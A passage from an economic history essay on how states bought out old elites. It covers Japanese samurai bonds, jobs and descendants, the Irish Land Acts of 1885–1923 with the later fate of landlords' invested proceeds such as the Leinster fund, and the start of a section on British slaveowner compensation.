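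Jha has no comparable result for Japan. The 2012 presentation gives national totals of bank stock and charts samurai numbers and tax burdens by domain, but doesn't estimate how the shares affected anyone's behaviour. Jha's curriculum vitae (2024) lists the full study of Japan, with Kris Mitchener and Masanori Takashima, as work in progress, and he told Singh in February 2026 that the research was still under way. A convincing test would need something like the Drake craze, perhaps similar castle towns that got their banks at different times for reasons unrelated to unrest.

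For now, bank shares seem unlikely to explain why most samurai stayed at home during the 1877 rebellion. Most of the new banks opened after it, and even at the peak fewer than one in ten bond recipients owned bank shares. Government bonds also already gave their owners a reason to want the government to survive, yet samurai in Kagoshima rebelled despite the prospect of receiving the best bonds in Japan.

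Bank shares could still have helped to keep the peace after 1877, when the revolts stopped. But the rebels had just lost a war to an army of conscripts, which would have discouraged others whatever they owned. Discontent also continued. Harootunian notes that many Japanese historians see the early "popular rights" movement, which campaigned for an elected parliament, as a continuation of samurai opposition by other means. Jha's argument is strongest for the lords, because they were few, their holdings were very large, and their bank had a financial stake in the government's victory before the fighting was over.

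### Places for the able

Yamada's explanation, which he calls elite redeployment, emphasizes jobs more than assets. The government gave posts to samurai with administrative skill or money, who were best able to lead a revolt, and separated them from their old lords and comrades. It offered the other samurai much less. The men it hired had reason to accept the new order, and the rest were poor and had few leaders.

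Yamada cites an estimate that the new state employed about 30% of former samurai, who at first held nearly 80% of public posts. Even Shizuoka sent many officials to Tokyo, because its men had studied Western subjects. Other former samurai went into teaching. In 1879 Japan had 677 private middle schools and 107 public ones, and the state later took over most of the private schools that samurai had founded. By another estimate, more than half of samurai households eventually earned an income from government service or business, but a very large number did not.

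Government employment fits the timing better than bank shares do, since the government had been hiring samurai since 1868. It also helps to explain why Shizuoka stayed quiet. But it failed to hold Saigō, the most dangerous of the former samurai, who gave up one of the highest posts in the country. It may still have limited the number of capable officers and administrators who followed him.

It is less certain that the government planned all this. Samurai had been running Japan's domains for more than two centuries, and a new state that needed clerks, policemen and teachers would probably have hired them even if nobody had feared a revolt. Yamada's evidence is also national, so it can't separate the effect of jobs from the effects of force and the rebels' poor coordination. A study would have to compare domains where the government hired many samurai with similar ones where it hired few.

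Still, about three times as many samurai got jobs as got bank shares, and they got them earlier. A salary also gave them enough to live on, which the bonds, at 29 yen a year, did not.

### The next generation

Samurai families remained strongly overrepresented at the top of Japanese society for decades. For *The Last or Lasting Samurai?* (2025), Ichimura, Sawada and colleagues digitised five editions of a national Who's Who. The editions were published between 1903 and 1939 and list 77,478 people. Samurai had been about 5% of the population, but men from samurai families made up 12% to 32% of the elite, depending on the occupation.

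Ichimura and colleagues then asked what schooling contributed. Until 1891 each prefecture could have only one publicly funded secondary school. When the government lifted the limit, many prefectures opened a second. In 37 prefectures, the researchers compared boys who were 13 or younger when the second school opened, and so could attend, with boys who were too old. The table gives the number of future elites per 1,000 boys born in each group, and the estimated effect of the new school.

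| Occupation | Samurai, before | Commoners, before | Ratio | Effect on samurai | Effect on commoners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-income managers | 4.31 | 1.28 | 3.4 | +8% (uncertain) | +24% |
| Senior officials and politicians | 2.13 | 0.30 | 7.1 | +79% | −17% (uncertain) |
| Doctors, lawyers and scholars | 3.84 | 0.68 | 5.6 | +20% (uncertain) | +23% |

Estimates marked "uncertain" could easily be due to chance. The new schools helped samurai sons enter government and commoners' sons enter mainly business and the professions, the fields where each group was already established. Across all these occupations, the samurai advantage was 4.3 to 1 before the new schools and 4.5 to 1 afterwards, so wider access to education did not narrow the gap.

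Most of the additional samurai officials had fathers who were not in the Who's Who. They rose through the imperial universities, and the number of samurai officials with no higher education hardly changed. From 1894, candidates for the central bureaucracy had to pass a competitive examination. Schooling clearly helped these families in a way that a father's high office cannot explain.

Connections probably mattered too. New schools on the sites of former castles or domain schools had more samurai pupils and produced more samurai officials. The pupils may have studied harder among other samurai or made useful friends, but the data do not distinguish between these explanations.

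It is much harder to tell what the bonds contributed, because the study does not record what each family owned. Secondary school cost 7.2 yen a year, or 36 yen for five years, and the government repaid the average small holder's 415 yen in 1891, just before the new schools began to open. Leaving aside board and lost wages, a family that still had its bonds could have paid the fees for several sons, but one that had sold them in 1880 might have had nothing left. To find out whether the bonds helped, researchers would need to compare the sons of families that kept their bonds with the sons of families that sold, using records that follow the same households from the bond register to the school roll.

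The bonds may not have been decisive. Samurai were the only group with regular access to secondary education before 1868, and they passed on their learning and ambitions whether or not they kept their savings. Many American slaveholding families regained their position after 1865 without any compensation. The samurai's lead was also smallest among high-income managers and largest in government, where education and familiarity with office counted for more. If bond wealth had been their main advantage, they should have stood out most among the rich.

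These findings concern a very small group. Before the second schools opened, about 9 in every 1,000 samurai boys reached the elite, compared with 2 in every 1,000 commoners. The other samurai boys do not appear in the Who's Who, and some may have worked as rickshaw pullers.

### What surnames can show

Nobody recorded samurai descent in later generations, so researchers have used surnames to trace it. Gregory Clark and Tatsuya Ishii, in *Social Mobility in Japan, 1868–2012* (2012), identified rare surnames that samurai families had held and looked for them in modern professions such as medicine, law and university teaching. Well over a century after the stipends ended, the names were still more common in those professions than in the population as a whole.

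This is surprising if families rise and fall as quickly as comparisons of fathers and sons usually suggest. If each generation keeps 40% of its parents' advantage, less than 3% is left after four generations (0.4⁴), which would be almost impossible to detect. At 80%, about 41% is left. Clark and Ishii therefore conclude that status in Japan is much more persistent than conventional estimates imply. One possible reason for the difference is that a son's income in a given year depends partly on luck, which averages out over everyone with the same surname.

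The method relies on surnames, which are an imperfect guide to descent. The government required commoners to adopt surnames in 1875, and some took names that samurai already used, which would make the samurai advantage look smaller than it was. Japanese families without a suitable heir often adopted a capable young man, who took their name. His success would count as inherited status even though he was born into another family. The rare names that historians can trace to samurai tend to belong to well-documented families, which were more often of high rank. The results may therefore describe the descendants of senior retainers better than those of a foot soldier with 20 yen a year.

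Researchers also cannot tell from surnames why the advantage lasted. A doctor with a samurai surname could equally have had a grandfather who kept his bonds, one who sold them to pay for school, or one who lost everything and became a village teacher.

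## How did Britain pay Irish landlords to sell?

Irish landlords, like the samurai, lost a large part of their income before the state offered to buy them out. Ireland was then part of the United Kingdom, and from 1870 governments in London lent Irish tenants money to buy their farms. Foley-Fisher and McLaughlin (2015), in *Capitalising on the Irish Land Question*, count £127 million of such loans by 1938, covering almost 15 million of the island's 21 million acres. More than half of the money was lent under the Irish Land Act of 1903, which gave landlords better terms than the acts before and after it.

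### Falling rents

The 25 years before 1877 were good for Irish farming. Mc Carthy (2017), in *From landlord to rentier*, finds that beef prices rose by 63% between 1850 and 1875, while rents rose by only 20% to 30% between 1850 and 1880. Land also sold well. In 1857, one estate in Clare and Cork sold for 26.7 times its annual rent.

Several bad harvests followed, while steamships and refrigeration brought in cheap food from the Americas and Australasia. Imports supplied 48% of Britain's wheat in 1872 and 77% in 1902. Irish tenants organised to demand lower rents, and many refused to pay during two campaigns, in 1879–81 and 1886–91. Lenders grew wary of Irish land, and some called in their mortgages.

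Parliament responded in 1881 by letting tenants ask a land court to fix their rent for 15 years. Landlords could apply too, but the court nearly always lowered the rent. The first round of rulings cut rents by an average of 20.7% and the second by 19.3%, so a rent of £100 in 1880 fell to £79 and then to £64, and landlords received no compensation.

Mc Carthy thinks this was very unjust. But he cites an estimate by Cormac Ó Gráda that landlords in Great Britain, most of whom faced no rent courts, also lost almost 30% of their income between 1880 and 1902. Cheap imports would probably have cut Irish rents heavily even if Parliament had done nothing.

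The courts also made land hard to sell. Few outsiders wanted a farm whose tenant could apply for another rent cut, so the tenant was usually the only possible buyer. He rarely had the money, and banks would not lend to him, partly because local people pressured anyone who bought a repossessed farm. Only the state was willing to lend on the scale required.

### From cash to stock

The first acts lent tenants two thirds or three quarters of the price, which mainly helped the richer ones. In 1885 the state began lending the whole price. Buyers repaid the loan through a land annuity, a fixed yearly payment that covered the interest and a little of the principal. The table shows how the main acts differed.

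| Act | Tenant's annuity (% of price) | Expected term | Landlord received | Total lent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1885 | 4% | 49 years | Cash | £7.7m (with earlier acts) |
| 1891 | 4% | 49 years | 2.75% stock | £10.9m (with 1896 act) |
| 1903 | 3.25% | 68.5 years | Cash plus 12% bonus | £68.9m |
| 1909 | 3.5% | 66 years | Mostly 3% stock | £11.8m |
| 1923 (Irish Free State) | 4.75% | 66 years | 4.5% bonds | £27.3m (with later acts) |

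Before 1903, farms sold for about 16 years' rent on average. A tenant whose rent had been £100 a year now paid a 4% annuity of £64. A landlord who invested his £1,600 at 4% also received £64 a year. The tenant gained the £36 a year that the landlord lost, which helps explain why tenants were keener to buy than landlords were to sell.

From 1891 the government paid landlords in land stock, a government-guaranteed bond, instead of raising cash for them. The stock paid 2.75%, so a landlord who kept £1,600 of it received only £44 a year. He could do better by selling it while the price was high. In 1897 the stock traded at an average of £112 for every £100 of face value, so his £1,600 would have fetched £1,790, but by 1903 it would have fetched £1,453. Sales of land fell with the price of the stock and had almost stopped by the start of the twentieth century, according to Cosgrove (2008), in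 *The Wyndham Land Act, 1903*.

The completed sales also created a new grievance, because most tenants who had bought their farms were paying less than neighbours who still paid rent.

### Why did Parliament pass the 1903 Act?

George Wyndham became chief secretary for Ireland, the minister in charge of Irish affairs, in 1900. He introduced a land bill in 1902 but withdrew it for lack of support. That December, representatives of landlords and tenants met in Dublin and agreed that tenants should become owners, with state help. Wyndham introduced a second bill within three months, and it later became law.

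Some historians think agitation forced the government to act. The United Irish League, founded in 1898 to break up large grazing farms, grew into a nationwide tenants' movement. In September 1900 T. W. Russell, a unionist MP, began a separate campaign among Ulster farmers for a law compelling landlords to sell, and the League adopted the demand two months later. Fergus Campbell argues that the League influenced the timing and content of the 1903 Act. Cosgrove gives more weight to Russell, whose campaign divided the government's supporters in Ulster.

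Others see the Act as a product of government policy. F. S. L. Lyons and Paul Bew treat it as part of "constructive unionism", the Conservative attempt to weaken the demand for Irish self-government by removing grievances. Bew denies that the League forced Wyndham to act and thinks landlords and tenants were both tired of constant litigation over rents. Philip Bull sees the Act as the outcome of a series of laws going back to 1870. Mc Carthy accepts much of this but emphasises Wyndham himself, who hoped to become prime minister and was a close friend of Arthur Balfour, prime minister from 1902.

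Wyndham's letters support Campbell and Cosgrove on the timing. In January 1901 he thought neither Parliament nor the press was ready for a land bill, but by November he was telling Balfour that it would be a calamity to wait until the agitation had gone further. Cosgrove also has a good case on the content, since Russell had proposed a landlords' bonus in 1900, before the Dublin conference to which Mc Carthy traces it.

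Yet the campaigners did not get compulsion, their main demand, and in November 1902 Wyndham told the cabinet that the agitation seemed to be dying down. He was more worried about the future, because about 70,000 tenants had bought their farms and some 400,000 could not. The earlier acts had created that division, which fits Bull's view. Wyndham's ambition and his friendship with Balfour best explain the size of the scheme, which he expected to cost about £100 million. A minister with less influence would probably have had to settle for another small act.

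### One farm under the 1903 Act

In the same cabinet paper, Wyndham explained that landlords would not sell if they lost income and tenants would not buy if the annuity was higher than the rent. The 1903 Act let each landlord and tenant agree a price within limits. If the courts had cut the rent twice, the annuity had to be 10% to 30% below the rent. For a rent of £100, this meant a price between £2,154 (£70 ÷ 0.0325) and £2,769 (£90 ÷ 0.0325). Within those limits, the Land Commission, which ran the scheme, could lend without inspecting the farm.

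Jones's *Land Purchase Acts of 1903 and 1909* gives an average price of 22 years' purchase, or 22 times the annual rent, so a farm with a rent of £100 cost £2,200. The tenant's annuity was 3.25% of this, or £71.50, so he saved £28.50 a year and his family would eventually own the farm outright. The landlord received the £2,200 plus a 12% bonus of £264, making £2,464. If he invested it all at 4%, he earned £98.56 a year, almost 99% of his former rent.

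The landlord earned £86 at 3.5%, the return Mc Carthy uses. Even this could match his old income after expenses, since he no longer had to pay an agent or lose money to unpaid rent.

But these percentages are based on a rent that the courts had already reduced. If the courts had cut the rent twice by the average amounts, it would have been about £156 in 1880, and £98.56 was 63% of that. As with the samurai, the terms look much less generous when measured from an earlier date.

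The reduced rents also complicate the charge that the 1903 Act overpaid landlords. Francis Channing, a Liberal MP, put the excess at £40 million. The price had risen 38%, from 16 years' purchase to 22, but it now applied to a lower rent. A farm that rented for £100 in 1880 would have sold for £1,269 at 16 years' purchase, after one court ruling had cut its rent. After a second cut, it would have sold for £1,408 at 22 years' purchase, and the bonus would have brought the landlord's payment to £1,577. That was 24% more than before, and about half of the increase was the bonus.

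The bonus mattered most to landlords in debt, because it normally went straight to them and their creditors could not claim it. Wyndham had wanted to favour small estates by paying a bonus of 15% on sales of up to £5,000, falling to 5% on those above £40,000. Parliament replaced this scale with a flat 12%. An estate that sold for £100,000 earned a £12,000 bonus instead of £5,000. John Dillon, a nationalist MP, complained in 1907 that rich landlords in the north and east had taken money intended for the poor estates of the west.

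### Who carried the difference?

Landlord and tenant could both gain because the state could borrow more cheaply than a tenant and was willing to lend for much longer. If the tenant had borrowed £2,200 privately at 5% for 35 years, he would have paid about £134 a year, well above his rent. Under the 1903 Act he paid £71.50 a year, of which £60.50 was interest and £11 went towards the principal. At 2.75% interest, these payments would take about 68.5 years to clear the debt, so most buyers would leave what remained of it to their children along with the farm.

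Unlike the cheap credit, the bonus was a gift of public money, and Parliament set aside £12 million for it. This was about nine years' spending on the Irish police. Wyndham said much of their work was protecting the farming industry.

The government also lost money on the stock it sold to pay for the farms. Investors would not pay full price for a 2.75% bond when they could earn more elsewhere, and the average issue price was £88.71 per £100 of stock. To raise £2,200, the Treasury had to issue £2,480 of stock, on which it owed £68.20 a year in interest. The tenant's interest payment fell £7.70 short of this, and the Treasury also had to repay an extra £280 of principal. An official committee estimated in 1908 that the shortfall on the whole scheme would be about £20 million.

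At first Irish ratepayers covered these losses, because the Treasury deducted them from its grants to Irish local authorities. Kildare County Council lost £8,454 in 1907 after the huge Leinster estate in the county was sold. The British exchequer took over the cost following protests from Irish MPs.

Delays in payment also cost some landlords money. The Treasury planned to raise no more than £5 million a year at first, but by the end of 1904 the Land Commission had received applications for £19 million and paid out only £4.2 million. Some sales took ten years. In the meantime, the landlord received 3.5% of the agreed price each year in place of rent, or £77 on this farm, while some landlords were paying 4% to 6% interest on their debts.

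### The later acts

The 1909 Act passed much of the loss on the stock to landlords. Except in compulsory sales, they now received 3% stock instead of cash, and the average price fell to 19 years' purchase. In 1913 land bonds yielded 3.78% on average, which made £100 of 3% stock worth about £79. A landlord who took the average price in stock at face value could sell it for the equivalent of 15 years' rent, or keep it and receive interest equal to 57% of his old rent each year (19 × 3%). Landlords still received a bonus, now on a sliding scale, but the state lent only £11.8 million in the following decade.

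The 1909 Act also introduced limited powers of compulsory purchase, mainly to enlarge the tiny farms of the west. The Irish Free State, which became self-governing in 1922, took these powers much further in its Land Act of 1923. It wanted to restore order in the countryside after the civil war, finish the transfer to tenants and divide other land among poor farmers. Landlords could no longer hold out for a better offer. They received 4.5% bonds, which Britain guaranteed too, although it no longer governed the country.

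### What backed the bonds?

Interest on the British land stock came first from the tenants' annuities. Under the prospectus for the 1903 stock, the British government guaranteed the interest, with any shortfall to be paid from the Consolidated Fund, its main account.

The bonds were still unpopular. A unionist MP called them "Bog Stock", and the government's savings banks had to buy a large share. By 1913 the Post Office Savings Bank alone held 44% of them.

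Foley-Fisher and McLaughlin collected daily prices from the Dublin Stock Exchange. The table gives their averages for all land bonds, weighted by the amount outstanding. From 1926 the averages include some bonds with higher coupons.

| Year | Price per £100 of face value | Yearly interest as % of price |
|---|---|---|
| 1892 | £96 | 2.9% |
| 1897 | £112 | 2.5% |
| 1903 | £91 | 3.0% |
| 1913 | £74 | 3.8% |
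| 1920 | £49 | 5.9% |
| 1931 | £66 | 4.6% |
| 1933 | £85 | 3.7% |
| 1935 | £95 | 3.3% |
| 1938 | £88 | 3.5% |

An investor who bought land bonds at the 1897 average price and sold at the 1920 average lost 56% of his money, before counting interest. Ordinary British government bonds also fell steeply, so the main cause was higher interest rates rather than distrust of Irish farmers. Irish events had some effect too, since land bonds moved more sharply than ordinary British bonds around partition and the civil war.

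### The annuities dispute

In 1903 Joseph Compton Rickett, a Liberal MP, warned that the Irish would be tempted to press Britain for political concessions. "You could not evict a country," he said, so no government could resist a large-scale strike against rent.

At independence the Free State agreed to go on collecting the annuities and sending them to London. A 1920 law let Northern Ireland keep its own, but that law never took effect in the south. The Fianna Fáil party promised to withhold the payments, won the 1932 election and stopped them that July. Foley-Fisher and McLaughlin call this a de facto default in *Irish Land Bonds* (2014). Britain retaliated with tariffs on Irish goods, mainly livestock.

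Farmers still owed annuities to the Irish government, but in 1933 the government halved them and cancelled arrears. The yearly payment on the farm that had once rented for £100 fell to £35.75. The halved annuities no longer covered the interest on the Free State's own land bonds, so Irish taxpayers had to make up the difference.

Holders of the older stock almost certainly continued to receive their interest. Britain had guaranteed it, and Foley-Fisher and McLaughlin conclude that British taxpayers bore the cost of the default. The average price of land bonds also rose, from £66 in 1931 to £77 in 1932 and £85 in 1933, as interest rates fell across the British market. Investors would not have paid more for the bonds if they had expected to lose their interest.

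By the 1930s, only about 5% of the government stock covered by Bank of Ireland records was held in the Free State, so fear of hurting its own savers can't have deterred the Irish government much. The British guarantee protected the stockholders.

The Anglo-Irish trade agreement of 1938 ended the dispute. Ireland paid a lump sum of £10 million, and Britain gave up its claim to the remaining annuities. At the original rates, the loans made before 1920 required about £3.4 million a year across the whole island, so £10 million was worth only a few years' payments. Most of the loans made under the 1903 Act still had more than thirty years to run, and British taxpayers had to cover the rest.

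## Why did many Irish landlords' money run out?

Irish landlords who sold their estates after 1903 often had more to live on at first than when they collected rents. Their money ran out later, mainly because they had lent nearly all of it at fixed interest rates shortly before prices more than doubled. Death duties, or taxes on inherited wealth, then took a large share of what remained.

The best evidence comes from the thesis by Mc Carthy, who had worked for forty years as an accountant and stockbroker. He studied the papers of four estates, including portfolio valuations, brokers' letters, tax returns and death duty declarations that historians had not used before. The duke of Leinster's estate in Kildare and Lord Clonbrock's in Galway were large. The others were Sir George Brooke's Coolgreany estate in Wexford and the small Dopping Hepenstall estate in Longford and Wicklow.

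Four estates are a very small sample, since Mc Carthy's later article for the Irish Farmers Journal puts the number of landlords who sold between 1903 and 1914 at well over 5,000. The sample may also make landlords look more careful than they were, because families that kept good records probably took more care of their money too. The four families invested almost everything they received. By one account, though, Sir Henry Moore of Mayo spent his £19,000 bonus in a few months of high living in Canada. The marquess of Sligo added twelve bathrooms to Westport House.

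### Higher incomes at first

All four earned more from their investments than they had kept from their rents after expenses.

| Estate | Net rent before sale | Investment income after sale | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leinster | £20,943 | £23,720 | 13% |
| Clonbrock | £6,329 | £8,036 | 27% |
| Coolgreany | £1,778 | £2,100 | 18% |
| Dopping Hepenstall | £330 | £350 | 6% |

These gains are not adjusted for inflation. Clonbrock's sale was not complete until 1914, and his income of £8,036 is for the tax year 1916–17, while the net rent is his accountant's estimate from 1905. Prices rose by about 40% in between, so he could buy roughly a tenth less with his larger income than with the old one.

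A landlord who sold might have done no better by keeping the land. The land courts would still have fixed his rents, and a third round of rulings was cutting rents by another 9% on average. Wartime inflation instead benefited the former tenants, who sold their produce at rising prices and paid the state a fixed annuity.

### The Leinster fortune

The Leinster estate was one of the first and largest to sell under the 1903 Act, and it had been short of money for decades. According to *The sale of the Leinster estate under the Wyndham Land Act, 1903* (Cosgrove, 2009), the fifth duke inherited debts of £290,000 in 1887, and nearly all the money from an earlier sale of 19,200 acres went towards paying them off. His son Maurice, the sixth duke, was still a minor in 1903, so his uncle, Lord Frederick FitzGerald, and Lord Kinnaird, a London banker, handled the sale as trustees.

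After costs and family charges, the trustees had £664,707 to invest. They lent £603,000 of it, or 91%, to five people as mortgages. Lord Tankerville alone borrowed £298,000, at 3.5%. Mc Carthy cannot explain this choice, since government bonds would have earned about as much and could have been sold at any time. Another borrower, Colonel Henry Denison, owed £59,000 and went bankrupt in 1916. Even so, the trustees seem to have got their money back. When Maurice died in February 1922, aged 35, the fund stood at £675,675, slightly more than in 1905.

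By then just over half of the fund was in stocks and bonds. Most of these were British government and municipal bonds, but the trustees also held £68,565 of railway stock and £48,982 of overseas bonds. The other £314,449 was still on loan. The fund earned about £31,600 a year, a third more than in 1905, but the cost of living had more than doubled.

| Date | Capital | Capital at 1905 prices | Yearly income | Income at 1905 prices |
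|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1905 | £664,707 | £664,707 | £23,720 | £23,720 |
| February 1922 | £675,675 | £325,600 | £31,600 | £15,200 |
| After death duty and family payments | £546,829 | £263,500 | £25,574 | £12,300 |

The death duty came to £108,846, and the trustees had to find another £20,000 for people the late duke had provided for. In real terms the family had lost 60% of its capital and almost half of its income in seventeen years. Most of the loss came before the duke died. At 1905 prices, the fund shrank by about £339,000 during his lifetime and by £62,000 afterwards.

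A landlord's family would have owed death duty even if it had kept the land. From 1894 the state taxed inherited land at its market value and refused to accept land as payment, so heirs often had to sell or mortgage part of the estate. The top rate rose from 8% in 1894 to 15% after the 1909 budget and 40% by 1919.

For the next decade falling prices helped anyone with a fixed income. By 1933 prices were about 28% lower than at the start of 1922. Interest rates also fell. In 1932 the government cut the interest on its 5% War Loan, a bond it had issued to pay for the First World War, to 3.5%. Holders could ask for their money back instead, but they would have struggled to find another safe investment that paid 5%. The Leinster trustees had held £34,210 of this stock in 1922. If they still had it ten years later, the cut cost them about £550 a year, or 2% of the fund's income. Railway stocks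 caused lasting losses, because lorries, buses and cars were taking the railways' business.

The family had also kept two great houses, Carton and Kilkea, and the land around them. By about 1920 these were losing roughly £8,000 a year, almost a third of the income left after death duty.

Maurice's brother Edward, the seventh duke, never received the income from the fund. In 1917, before he inherited, he had sold his future rights to the financier Henry Mallaby-Deeley. In return he had £67,000 of debts paid off and received £1,000 a year, according to The Irish Aesthete's *How it all came crashing down* (2014). The Leinster Leader's *Sale of Leinster Estates* (1922) called this a sound investment for the financier and said the property would return to the FitzGeralds when Edward died. On paper Mallaby-Deeley recovered the £67,000 in under three years, although he also paid for the upkeep of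 a largely empty Carton, as Kildare Libraries' *Tragedy and Folly … The Fall of the Dukes of Leinster* records.

If Edward's income stayed at £1,000 a year until his death in 1976, it was by then worth less than £170 in the money of the year he became duke. Dooley's *The decline and fall of the dukes of Leinster, 1872-1948* records that he died poor in a one-room bedsit in London. His own bargain had ruined him, regardless of what the trustees did with the fund, and the trust at least stopped him from selling the capital.

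### A careful investor in Galway

The fourth Lord Clonbrock managed his money much more cautiously. He had long experience as a trustee for relatives, kept a record of his dividends and spread about £213,000 over some sixty holdings. When a promoter suggested he put £50,000 into Vancouver mortgages paying about 6%, he consulted an acquaintance at his club and invested only £5,596. The largest borrower soon stopped paying interest, but Clonbrock's son recovered roughly the original sum in 1921.

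Despite this care, the fortune shrank. Clonbrock died in 1917 and his son in 1926, and death duties came to about £54,000, a quarter of the proceeds from the estate's sale. About £121,000 remained, apart from heirlooms and some unsold land. At 1914 prices that was worth £64,000, or 30% of the original proceeds. Inflation alone would have reduced the proceeds to 53% of their original real value.

Clonbrock's sixty holdings limited his loss if one borrower failed to pay. But only 3% of his money was in ordinary shares, whose dividends can rise with a company's profits. Almost everything else paid a fixed return, so inflation reduced the value of all of it at once.

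Inflation also distorts one of Mc Carthy's comparisons. In 1976 the contents of Clonbrock House sold for £185,000, and a sword that had belonged to Napoleon sold for another £50,000. He points out that the total was more than the whole estate had fetched, before allowing for inflation, but it was worth only about £17,000 in 1914 money.

### When would the Leinster fund have run out?

Mc Carthy built a model of the Leinster fund to show what inflation could do to such a fortune. The fund starts in 1922 with £546,829, which earns £25,574 a year, and the model assumes the family wants to keep buying as much as that income bought in 1922. While prices are below their 1922 level, the family saves the surplus. Once prices rise above that level, it sells investments to cover the shortfall. The fund grows until 1939, then shrinks, slowly at first and then quickly, and runs out in 1978.

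Mc Carthy's arithmetic contains two mistakes. He adds up the yearly inflation rates instead of compounding them. His rates add up to 210%, which would make prices in 1978 about three times as high as at the start, but compounding them makes prices 7.2 times as high. He also keeps the income at £25,574 whatever the size of the fund, so in his calculation the family earns nothing on its savings and loses no interest when it sells investments.

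If the inflation rates are compounded, the fund runs out in 1974. If it also earns 4.7% on whatever it holds each year, it lasts until 1975, because the savings of the 1920s and 1930s keep earning interest. Mc Carthy's date is only three years off, but this is partly luck, since some of his mistakes make the date too early and others make it too late.

The model also leaves out changes in the price of the investments. By Mc Carthy's own figures, government bonds fell 67% in price between 1922 and 1974, so a family that sold them to pay its bills would have run out of money sooner. But borrowers would have repaid some of the loans in full, and the trustees could have lent that money again at the higher interest rates of later decades. The model leaves out income tax too, which would have made the money run out much sooner, since the top British rate reached 97.5% in 1945.

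The assumption about spending matters most. If the family had spent only the interest, the fund would never have run out, but by 1978 the £25,574 would have bought just 14% of what it bought in 1922. To keep the fund's real value until 1978, the family could have spent only about £11,100 a year at 1922 prices, before tax. Nobody could have worked out that limit in 1922, and keeping to it would have left only about £3,100 a year after the losses at Carton and Kilkea.

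The model does not reflect what the family actually spent, because Edward had sold the income, and Mc Carthy has only anecdotal evidence that the fortune later disappeared. The corrections do not change the model's main conclusion that money lent at 4.7% could not support the same standard of living for two generations, and that a family that wanted to preserve its capital would have had to live on less than half as much.

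### Were the landlords to blame?

Mc Carthy concludes that landlords who ruined themselves through extravagance, bad investments or poor planning "had only themselves to blame", though elsewhere in his thesis he puts more of the blame on their advisers. He also says investors could be forgiven for overlooking inflation, since they had not seen its effects for over forty years. Prices in 1903 were the same as in 1883.

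The more forgiving view fits his evidence better. Many estates belonged to family trusts, which paid the income to the head of the family and reserved the capital for his heirs. Trustees therefore had good reason to avoid shares that paid little now and might grow later. The 1903 Act listed government and company bonds that they could buy. Cosgrove reports that the Leinster trustees at first refused to accept less than 26 years' purchase, saying they had no power to reduce the young duke's income.

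Trusts also stopped their beneficiaries from spending the capital. Sir George Brooke received about £2,000 a year from the Coolgreany trust, on top of his income from the family wine business and the Bank of Ireland. He still had to sell his Dublin house in 1911 to pay his debts, but he could not spend the trust's capital.

The alternatives did not look attractive at the time. House prices in Dublin fell by 25% between 1900 and 1911, and in London by 36% between 1903 and 1915. Owners of shops and offices typically granted leases of 99 years or more at a fixed rent, which protected them from inflation no better than a bond. Ordinary shares lost 20% of their real value between 1903 and 1930, while government bonds lost 60%.

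During the First World War, the Treasury urged investors to sell foreign securities and buy War Loan. Lambert Dopping Hepenstall put the entire £10,000 from his Wicklow land into it in March 1915. By 1921 he had apparently sold the stock and had £9,871 in the bank, but prices were more than double their 1914 level.

The landlords' decisions after the war are easier to criticise, because inflation was no longer a remote possibility. In 1922 the Leinster fund was still almost entirely in fixed-return investments. Yet over the next decade the trustees seemed to have been right. Government bonds rose by about 27% between 1920 and 1930, while shares gained about 19% even after the crash of 1929, so an investor who learned from recent experience would have kept the bonds.

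The loan to Tankerville is harder to excuse. The trustees risked almost half the fund on one borrower for no extra return, even if they later got the money back.

Mc Carthy contrasts the Leinster family with the heirs of William Rockefeller, who left $50 million in 1922. They drew $9.5 million over the next fifteen years, and the estate was still worth $102 million before tax when the executors sold its assets. But Rockefeller's money was mainly in oil companies and a copper company he had founded, so he knew far more about his investments than an Irish landlord could. His heirs also drew only about 1.3% of the original sum each year, whereas the Leinster family in the model draws 4.7%. At the Rockefellers' rate, the Leinster fund would have paid £6,900 a year, less than the family's houses lost each year.

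Mc Carthy's other example is the Grosvenors, Cadogans and other families who are still rich because they own large parts of central London. They already owned this land when Irish landlords were selling theirs, whereas someone who bought London houses in 1903 would have paid close to the highest price for years.

Both examples explain in hindsight why a fortune survived. They leave out the families of investors who in 1903 put their money into mining companies that failed or buildings that lost their tenants. A fairer test is the average return on each kind of investment. Mc Carthy cites Barclays figures showing that £100 invested in British shares in 1900 was worth about £28,200 in real terms by 2016, while £100 in government bonds was worth about £450. These totals assume that the owner reinvested every dividend, which a family living on its dividends could not do. They still suggest that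 landlords would have been wise to hold some shares, but very few people would have told them so in 1903.

### Houses, power and standing

Landlords also lost many of their houses and most of their local power, and bad investments were only part of the reason. Between 1920 and 1923 arsonists burned almost 300 country houses, according to Open House's *Burning the Big House*, a review of Terence Dooley's history of the attacks. The New Statesman's review (2022) emphasises Dooley's finding that the attackers associated the owners with the British Crown, but that many also wanted land. The sales to tenants had not ended the demand for land, because landlords usually kept the land around their houses and many of their neighbours still had none.

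Carton survived the fires, but its sale in the late 1940s ended the FitzGeralds' connection with Kildare, which went back to the 1180s, as Irish Newspaper Archives' *Carton House for sale* notes. After 1929, the family at Clonbrock could no longer afford servants or repairs.

A comparison with the north suggests that money did not decide how long landlords kept their political influence. Landlords in the six counties that became Northern Ireland, which Purdue examines in *The Big House in the North of Ireland*, had sold under the same laws as southern landlords. Mc Carthy finds that the investments Purdue describes closely resemble those of the southern families he studied. In the Irish Examiner's *Fall of the landed class*, Purdue explains that taxes and wages had made large houses expensive to run throughout Ireland long before partition.

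Yet northern landlords remained prominent in politics and society until the early 1970s. Most shared their tenants' religion and unionist politics, and they had close ties with business in Ulster. In the south, a largely Catholic middle class took power after independence and had little use for the old landlords, mostly Protestants who had supported the union with Britain.

The northern families lost their influence more slowly, first to Belfast's merchants and later to populist political movements. Quite a few still live in their ancestral homes, but the public barely notices them, according to *The Big House in the North of Ireland*, History Ireland's review of Purdue's book.

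## Did compensation keep slaveowners rich?

When Britain ended slavery in the Caribbean, Mauritius and the Cape, Parliament gave slaveowners £20 million for the people they had held as property. The freed people received nothing, and Parliament made them go on working without pay as "apprentices", which in effect compensated the owners a second time.

Compensation protected many slaveowners from loss, and it protected their creditors even better. It is less clear whether the money kept owners' families rich in the long run. Slaveowners in the American South got almost no compensation, yet by 1940 their grandsons were doing about as well as the grandsons of white neighbours who had been equally wealthy before the Civil War.

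### How Parliament divided £20 million

The £20 million payment equalled about 40% of the British government's spending in 1833, according to Full Fact's *This is what we know about the government loan* (2020). The government borrowed £15 million from a syndicate led by the bankers Nathan Mayer Rothschild and Moses Montefiore, and paid that part in cash. It paid the other £5 million in 3.5% government stock, mainly to owners in four colonies.

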